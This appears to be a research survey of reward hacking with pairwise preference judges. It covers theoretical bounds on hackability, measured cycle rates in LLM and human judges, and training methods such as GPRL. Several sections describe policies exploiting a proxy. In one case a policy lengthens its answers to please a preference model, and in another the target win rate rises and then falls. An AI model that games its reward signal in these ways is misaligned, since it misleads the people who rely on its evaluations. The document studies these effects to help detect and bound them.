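The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ π(y)²/μ(y) − 1, measures how far π has moved from the reference policy μ. It grows quickly when π favors responses that μ rarely gives.

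1. Divide each margin by its spread, giving z = s/σ and z̃ = s̃/σ̃. Over responses drawn from μ, both have mean 0 and variance 1, so z̃ − ρz has variance 1 − ρ².
2. The average of z̃ − ρz under π is the sum of (π(y) − μ(y))(z̃(y) − ρz(y)). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ².
3. Rearranging gives the bound.

In the table, the policy that always gives b has a χ² of 9. The bound allows its target win rate to be as low as 28%, and the actual rate is 35%.

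In some sequential environments no available policy makes the right-hand side positive, as Laidlaw and colleagues show. With one prompt and every policy available, there is always one that does. The construction, worked out here, changes each response's probability in proportion to its proxy margin:

π(y) = μ(y)(1 + t z̃(y)).

For any t > 0 that keeps the probabilities nonnegative, this policy's margin over μ under the target is exactly tρσ. So if the correlation is positive, modestly reweighting the reference toward what the proxy ranks higher gives a policy that beats the reference under the target.

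In the example, the largest possible t gives a policy with 60% a and 40% b. It beats the reference 62.6% of the time under the proxy and 56.6% under the target. If training continues to the best response, b, the proxy win rate rises to 71% and the target win rate drops to 35%. Measured against this one opponent, the target win rate rises and then falls, which is the familiar pattern of reward hacking.

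The reweighted policy also maximizes the proxy's win rate minus a penalty on χ², provided the penalty is strong enough to keep every probability positive. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind against the Kullback-Leibler penalty that developers normally use. In the language-model test, the best χ² penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94 and the best Kullback-Leibler penalty gave 16.81, both above the reference policy's 16.37. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation across training runs with the Kullback-Leibler penalty, so I would not call the χ² penalty clearly better.

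The choice of what to penalize mattered more in the sequential tests. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the reference policy scored −72.6 thousand. Penalizing changes in the policy's actions gave −74.8 thousand with χ², while penalizing changes in its visit counts gave −47.6 thousand. Small changes in dose had added up to very different glucose levels. The distinction disappears when a policy gives a single complete response to a prompt.

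### Hacking by a margin

A different way to relax the definition keeps all pairs of policies but ignores narrow results. Call two preference functions (ε, δ)-hackable if some policies π and π' satisfy

πᵀÃπ' > ε and πᵀAπ' < −δ.

The definition with margins requires that the proxy prefer π by more than ε and the target disprefer it by more than δ. Setting both margins to zero gives the strict definition. Setting only ε to zero gives the win-rate version of Skalse and colleagues' first suggestion, which requires a minimum loss under the target and any gain, however small, under the proxy.

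This kind of hacking requires the two margins for a pair of policies to differ by more than ε + δ. That cannot happen if P̃(y ≻ y') and P(y ≻ y') never differ by more than ε + δ, because the difference between the margins is an average of the differences for pairs of responses. This result does not require transitivity and holds for every set of policies, finite or infinite.

The relaxation helps, for example, with a judge that declares a tie whenever the majority is 55% or less. Such a judge is usually hackable in the strict sense, but it is never off by more than 0.05, so no pair of policies can have opposite margins that are both above 0.025.

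The condition is stricter than necessary, because multiplying every margin by the same positive number does not create hacking. A less strict version, also derived here, allows for this scaling. If for some k > 0 no entry of Ã − kA is larger than ε + kδ, the functions are not (ε, δ)-hackable, since hacking would make πᵀ(Ã − kA)π' exceed ε + kδ. When ε and δ are both zero, the condition becomes Ã = kA, the proportional margins of the strict theorem.

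For the two Bradley-Terry judges from the start of this section, the simple condition rules out opposite margins that are both above 0.15. With k = 2.5, the better condition lowers this threshold to 0.043. The threshold cannot be lowered further, because a policy that gives a with probability 2/7 and c with probability 5/7 beats b by 0.043 under the proxy and loses to it by 0.043 under the target.

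Both conditions concern the largest error over all pairs of responses. A test set gives only the average error on the sampled pairs, but a policy can put all its probability on the responses where the judge is most wrong. The margins also apply to one comparison at a time, so small losses over many successive comparisons can still add up to a large one.

### One tolerance for two world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes its own definition in a similar way. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if some policy beats another by more than ε in expected return under the first model and loses to it by more than ε under the second. Using one tolerance, rather than the two in the definition above, makes sense there because the same reward function measures both gaps. Separate tolerances are more useful for preference functions, since one may give probabilities close to 1/2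 while the other gives probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The relaxed definition allows a positive result that the strict one did not. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions for any state and action (the most by which they can disagree about the probability of an event at the next step). The models are not ε-exploitable on any policy set if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, is at most

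H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d) ].

With d = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. A rougher rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/d), so the largest allowed inversion grows with the square of the horizon.

A similar but simpler result, derived here, holds for judges of whole trajectories. If the two models' random choices are coupled as closely as possible, the models give the same trajectory of T transitions with probability at least 1 − Td. Margins lie between −½ and ½, so replacing one model with the other changes a win rate by at most 2Td, Td for each of the two policies. Opposite margins larger than ε are therefore impossible if T is at most ε/d. With d = 0.01 and a tolerance ε of 10 percentage points, this covers trajectories of up to 10 steps.

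The win-rate bound grows linearly with the horizon and the return bound grows quadratically, largely because they are measured in different units. The largest possible return also grows with the horizon, and as a share of that maximum, the return bound grows linearly too.

### Repairing a proxy against a reference

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the reference-policy definition in practice. Its method trains a policy on a hand-written proxy, collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and a reference policy's, adds a learned correction to the proxy, and repeats. The paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The repaired reward is then unhackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. It is also unhackable in the strict sense, but only on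 the set containing just the trained and reference policies.

The proof assumes noiseless preferences that depend on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behavior. It also assumes that the repaired reward agrees with every preference collected, which is impossible if those preferences form a cycle.

Part of the guarantee still holds when the judge's preferences are cyclic, by an argument worked out here for a single prompt. Suppose the reference always gives the same response. Every comparison then includes that response, so the comparisons cannot form a cycle and some reward fits them all. If the policy trained on this reward settles on a response that the judge has already compared with the reference's, the reward ranks it at least as high as the reference's, so the judge must have done so too. With two reference responses, x and y, the argument can fail. The judge might prefer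 x to p, p to y, y to q and q to x, where p and q come from earlier rounds. No reward fits all four preferences.

The experiments cannot show how often this matters, because the simulated preferences came from a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward. The repaired rewards produced policies better than the reference in all four test environments, but in the insulin simulator, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the policy at which the repair stopped but not every policy that further training might reach.

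### Degrees of catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes using a single reference policy. The developer chooses the reference, and if it is very good, a policy can fall below it without doing harm. A single threshold also cannot distinguish a policy slightly worse than the reference from one far worse.

The paper therefore uses two reference points. The baseline value V₀ is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V₁ is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as filling a Minecraft world with random blocks where players had built a city. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

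V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀.

In the paper's grid-world example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V₁ is 0, so a value of 3.9 or less is ½-catastrophic.

The right-hand side is the expected return of a lottery that gives the orthogonal outcome with probability η and the baseline otherwise. A natural translation, proposed here, is to call a policy η-catastrophic if it wins at most half its contests against this lottery.

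The translation loses the distinction between degrees of harm that motivated the definition. The paper's example of a harmful but not catastrophic outcome is a robot that knocks over a vase. A judge who never errs always prefers the baseline to the broken vase, and the broken vase to random blocks. The judge therefore prefers the robot to the lottery in a share η of comparisons, which makes the robot η-catastrophic for every η up to ½. A robot that destroyed most of the city would get the same rating, as long as the judge still preferred the ruins to random blocks.

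Cycles can also reverse the scale of catastrophe. In the original definition, a policy that is catastrophic to a high degree is also catastrophic to every lower degree. But suppose a judge prefers the policy to the baseline, the baseline to the orthogonal outcome, and the orthogonal outcome to the policy, all by the same margin. The policy is then η-catastrophic for every η of at least ½ and for no η below ½.

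## How intransitive real preferences are, and how preference-model proxies behave in training

Most of the cycles discussed so far came from constructed examples. How much they matter in practice depends on how often real judges produce them. Most available measurements come from language models that compare two answers at a time.

### Cycle rates for language-model judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chat models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model. For four sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the language-model judge's three pairwise verdicts were intransitive. Language models often favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers had the judge compare each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results.

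*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three newer models as judges of long answers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model called JEV compare every pair among 80 responses as part of a set of political science replications.

| Judge | What it compared | Triples that cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | three models' answers to an instruction | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | the same answers | 20.9% to 22.9% |
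| GPT-4o | long answers to a question | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | long answers to a question | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | long answers to a question | 15.3% |
| JEV | 80 responses, every pair | 0.8% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair of three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to that rate, and Xu and colleagues suspect it could not tell the answers apart by quality. GPT-4-Turbo cycled most often when the three models being compared were about equally good, and least often when one was clearly the worst.

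The long-answer rates are not directly comparable with the others because *LFQA-HP-1M* excludes triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, which raises its rates.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries from eight systems for each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of documents contained at least one cycle of three summaries. These shares can be high even when cycles are rare, because eight summaries form 56 triples. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of cycling, 43% of documents would contain a cycle. The paper describes the violations as sparse and concentrated in a few documents. On the worst document, Mistral Small's choices made cycles of 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%). Choosing at random would produce 14 cycles on average, and the maximum without ties is 20, so the judge's choices gave no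 usable ranking for that document.

Cycles over single responses can disappear with averaging. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models (1,140 triples). This is the reverse of the dice example, in which policies cycled although responses didn't. A few cycles did appear when they put the answers in a random order and asked only once about each pair. The 20 models also differ a lot in quality. The result may not hold for successive checkpoints of a single model, which are more alike, because GPT-4-Turbo's preferences cycled most among similar models.

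The models still ranked in a different order when the baseline was Llama-3-70B than when it was Claude 3 Opus. As the earlier Bradley-Terry examples showed, a ranking can depend on the baseline even when the preferences contain no cycle.

### Noise, position bias or a real cycle?

Position bias can create a cycle by itself. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer and sees the pairs as (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a). It then picks a over b, b over c and c over a, regardless of the answers' content.

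The order of the options affects JEV's verdicts mainly in close calls. JEV judged 27,367 pairs in both orders, and swapping the order changed the winner in about 9% of them. About 84% of those changes came from pairs where JEV gave its chosen option less than a 50% chance, which is possible when a judge can also declare a tie. No winner changed among the 12,103 pairs where it gave its choice more than a 95% chance.

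Xu and colleagues still found cycles after averaging over both orders, and they conclude that position bias is a significant cause but not the only one. They also tried six prompt templates, and *ELSPR* (2025) describes the resulting improvement as limited.

Random error is harder to rule out, because a judge with a consistent ranking will sometimes produce a cycle by mistake. Two studies test for this directly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) showed language models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, balancing the order in which the stories appeared. It then compared the choices with three statistical models of transitive choice, each of which allows for inconsistent answers in a different way. The choices often did not fit any single scale of moral wrongness.

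Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter property called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. Every Bradley-Terry judge has this property. For every combination of model and dataset, large violations were more common than independent noise around a single ranking would produce (p < 0.01).

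JEV satisfied the weaker requirement, that a should beat c at least half the time, in 98.4% of ordered triples, but satisfied the strong requirement in only 80.2%. The second figure matters more for hackability over stochastic policies, because an unhackable proxy must have margins proportional to the target's, and no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the probabilities in the triples that fail the strong requirement. Some of those failures may be small errors between nearly equal probabilities.

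Some developers remove cycles before training. *ELSPR* removes them from the data used to train evaluator models, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) removes them from AI feedback, on the assumption that cycles come mostly from random error. If that is right, the filter brings the proxy closer to the target. If the target is cyclic, the filter does harm, because a strictly ranked proxy is always hackable with a cyclic target. *Voting with the Graph* accepts that some cycles may be real and suggests looking for them by comparing several judges or by checking whether the same rock-paper-scissors pattern recurs across samples.

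### People choosing between driving policies

Comparable rates for people are hard to find. *LFQA-HP-1M* is a dataset of human preferences, but its cycle rates are for model judges. A dataset can reveal a cycle of three only if people compare every pair among three responses to the same prompt.

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, did collect every pairing, for policies instead of single responses. They showed people animations of simulated self-driving cars and asked which of two programs they would rather ride with. In the first phase, 50 people compared five programs:

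- A keeps to the right lane and drives slowly.
- B keeps to the left lane and drives as fast as it can.
- C is conservative and avoids collisions.
- D steers toward other cars and obstacles.
- E prefers the center lane and overtakes when it can.

A majority preferred C to each of the others, so C was the minimax winner. The group's preferences contained no cycle. Each person judged all ten pairs, so the number of individuals with cyclic preferences could be counted from the raw answers, but the paper gives only group totals.

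In the second phase, 41 people compared the five programs with two randomized policies, R1 and R2, which Bhatia and colleagues designed to do acceptably on several criteria at once. R2 mixes 65% E, 31% C and small shares of the other three programs. Of the 41 people, 66% preferred R2 to C.

If preferences between policies followed the win-rate relation, this could not happen, because C would win at least half the time against any mixture of the five programs. The table compares the measured results with the averages calculated here from the first-phase data.

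| Opponent | R1, implied | R1, measured | R2, implied | R2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 66% | 68% | 66% |
| B | 55% | 76% | 56% | 73% |
| C | 40% | 29% | 42% | 66% |
| D | 52% | 59% | 53% | 56% |
| E | 52% | 39% | 53% | 51% |

With 41 people, chance alone moves a result by about 8 points. The gaps for B and between R2 and C are much larger. The evidence that R2 actually beats C is weaker. Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03, but they hypothesized that at least one of R1 and R2 would beat C. Allowing for two attempts roughly doubles the p-value to 0.06.

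The gaps probably arise because R2 chooses among the programs again every 18 time steps instead of keeping one for the whole drive. An 80-step drive can contain five choices, so the car may begin cautiously and then start overtaking, which none of the five programs does. R2's drives are therefore new responses, and we cannot infer how people will rate them from comparisons among the original five. The agents in the hallway example differed in the same way.

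Bhatia and colleagues instead explain that people weigh several criteria and like a policy that is acceptable on all of them. Their subjects also judged whole programs from several animations, rather than comparing one drive from each program. The study can't separate these explanations, but it shows when policy preferences can safely be computed from response preferences. The comparisons must cover the complete responses that the policies produce, and the target must be an average over pairs of responses. A chatbot that picks one of two models at random for each answer meets the first condition, but one that switches models halfway through an answer does not.

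The study also asked which program was more conservative, and here the group's answers do form a cycle. R2 beat C with 71%, C beat E with 59%, and E beat R2 with 61%. This is weak evidence of a cycle in human judgments, because the last two majorities could be due to chance and different people compared C and E.

### Training on cyclic preferences

In the early training experiments, researchers built the preference cycles themselves. In 2024, Swamy and colleagues combined three populations, each with consistent preferences over three options, so that the combined preferences formed a cycle. Their self-play method came very close to the exact minimax winner for a range of population sizes. A competing method that repeatedly refit a reward model eventually produced a single option almost every time.

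They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. Between two final positions, the judge preferred the one up to 45 degrees further around the center or, if both were in the same slice, the one further out. As training went on, the robot kept sweeping around in full circles at an average radius of about 10. The even spread over directions expected of the minimax winner therefore appears across the whole run, not at any single checkpoint.

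Neither experiment could show a hacked step, because the method trained directly on the target. A third test came closer by randomly reversing some of the judge's verdicts, and self-play then did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks. But random reversals at a fixed rate leave the proxy unhackable, so the worse performance must come from the difficulty of learning from noisy verdicts.

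Later work has moved to larger models and real preference data. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL to beat their own previous versions. The training data came from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between pairs of images. Their method outperformed earlier preference-based methods. They motivate it with rock-paper-scissors, where preferences form a cycle, but self-play could help for other reasons, so the improvement doesn't show that people's preferences over images are cyclic.

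Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) question the win rate in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, because an average can hide rare but terrible responses. They change the target, in the terms used here, by replacing the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. They report better safety win rates with no significant loss in overall preference.

### A preference model with room for cycles

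Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on the general preference model that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. It turns each response into a vector of length 1 and splits the vector's coordinates into k planes. In each plane, the score of y over y' is

s(y, y') = |v| |v'| sin θ,

where v and v' are the two vectors' parts in that plane and θ is the angle from v' to v. The probability that y beats y' is σ of the weighted sum of these scores. This is the same geometry as the rock-paper-scissors triangle, and three responses spaced 120° apart in one plane form a cycle.

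Their training method, GPRL, samples eight responses to each prompt and averages each response's score against the other seven, separately in each plane. It then rescales the averages so that every plane has the same spread, and adds them across planes. The comparison methods included GRPO and two iterative methods, GPO and SPPO. GRPO also rates each response relative to others for the same prompt, but it uses a single reward. SPPO has the same full name as Swamy and colleagues' method but is a different method.

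All methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Umer and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry and general preference models on the same data. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the resulting policies' answers to AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 prompts with its own. Because GPT-4-Turbo favors long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter reward or preference models.

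| Method | Model of preferences | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.37% | 38.56% | 1,969 |
| GPO | general | 38.98% | 41.54% | 3,249 |
| SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.55% | 40.92% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | general | 39.45% | 41.64% | 2,385 |
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | general | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

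(The paper gives the lengths in tokens, but it capped GPRL's training responses at 512 tokens, so they are probably characters.)

For both GPO and SPPO, switching from the Bradley-Terry model to the general one made answers longer, raised the raw win rate and lowered the length-controlled win rate. The same happened with 2-billion-parameter models. GPT-4-Turbo was not used in training, so the push toward length must have come from the preference model. The policy exploited the preference model even though that model could represent cycles.

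GPRL did much better, with the shortest answers in the table, but this doesn't show that cycles matter. Umer and colleagues treat the one-plane version, which scored 44.21%, as equivalent to a Bradley-Terry reward, and credit the rise to 56.51% to the extra planes. A single plane can already represent a cycle, though, as the 120° example shows. Their argument for the equivalence also uses vectors that are not all of length 1, although the model requires them to be. The gain might instead come from scoring several qualities separately and rescaling each. Three ordinary reward models treated the same way would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

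Replacing the per-plane rescaling with one common scale for all planes lowered the length-controlled win rate to 52.34% and raised the average length to 2,104. The per-plane rescaling also means that GPRL optimizes something other than the preference model's own win rate. Changing the planes' relative weights changes the ratios between margins, so GPRL's objective and that win rate are in general a hackable pair over all stochastic policies.

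GPRL also has a controller that detects when the differences between responses concentrate in one plane, then gives that plane less weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the controller, the length-controlled win rate over five epochs was 49.7%, 55.9%, 52.8%, 51.5% and 47.8%. With it, the rate stayed near 56.5% from the third epoch on.

The first sequence looks like reward hacking with a preference model as the proxy, but every point is a score against the same opponent, and the paper doesn't report whether the preference model preferred the fifth epoch's policy to the second's. It is also unclear how the controller helped. It acts only when its measure of concentration exceeds 0.2. At the end of the third epoch, the controlled run was already 3.7 points ahead, but the measure was only 0.11 in the run without the controller. The measure may have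 briefly exceeded 0.2 during training.

### What Proposition 2 guarantees

Umer and colleagues' Proposition 2 is about a policy that exploits one plane. Compared with a balanced policy, it gains g in that plane and loses an amount d in each of the others. The proposition says that GPRL gives the exploiting policy a lower total score if

Σ λd > λ*g,

where the sum runs over the other planes, λ is each plane's weight and λ* is the weight of the exploited plane.

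The proof subtracts the balanced policy's total from the exploiting policy's, which gives λ*g − Σ λd. This difference is negative exactly when the inequality holds, so the condition and the conclusion are the same statement. The main experiments use three planes, each with weight 1. GPRL therefore rejects a policy that gains 1.5 in one plane and loses 0.8 in each of the other two, but rewards one that gains 1.5 and loses only 0.6 in each.

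Umer and colleagues argue that rescaling makes the inequality likely to hold because it limits how large g can be. With eight responses, no response can lead another by more than four standard deviations in one plane. But rescaling sets no minimum on the losses, so a policy that does much better in one plane and slightly worse in the others still wins.

The paper contrasts this with a single reward, which always favors the exploiting policy if it gives that policy a higher score. The same is true of GPRL's total, and a single reward equal to that weighted sum would accept and reject the same policies, so the proposition doesn't depend on cycles. The proposition also covers only what the planes measure. If none of them captures factual accuracy, for example, a loss of accuracy doesn't affect the inequality. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that GPRL cannot recover a quality its preference model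 doesn't represent.

### The missing measurement

No published experiment seems to have measured hackability between preference functions directly. Measuring it directly would mean having the preference model used in training and an independent judge compare the same pairs of policies from a training run, then counting how often they pick opposite winners.

Umer and colleagues reported the outside judge's verdicts but not the preference model's. Swamy and colleagues had no target separate from the proxy. Liu, Yu and colleagues used two judges but measured progress against a single opponent.

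Xu and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how often a judge's ranking disagrees with a human one when the models are not checkpoints from a single run. They compared GPT-4-Turbo's ranking of the 20 models with the one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, was 82.1% when GPT-4-Turbo compared every model with one baseline and 86.3% when it compared every model with every other. If there were no ties, the two rankings ordered 17 of the 190 pairs differently in the first case and 13 in the second. Training against the judge would probably increase the disagreement, because training favors whatever the judge overrates. Rankings also cannot show cycles, so a proper test would need the head-to-head results.

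Such a test is feasible with model judges. Twenty checkpoints give 190 pairs, and about 400 comparisons per pair are enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% at two standard errors. Each judge would therefore give about 76,000 verdicts, which would be expensive with a panel of people.
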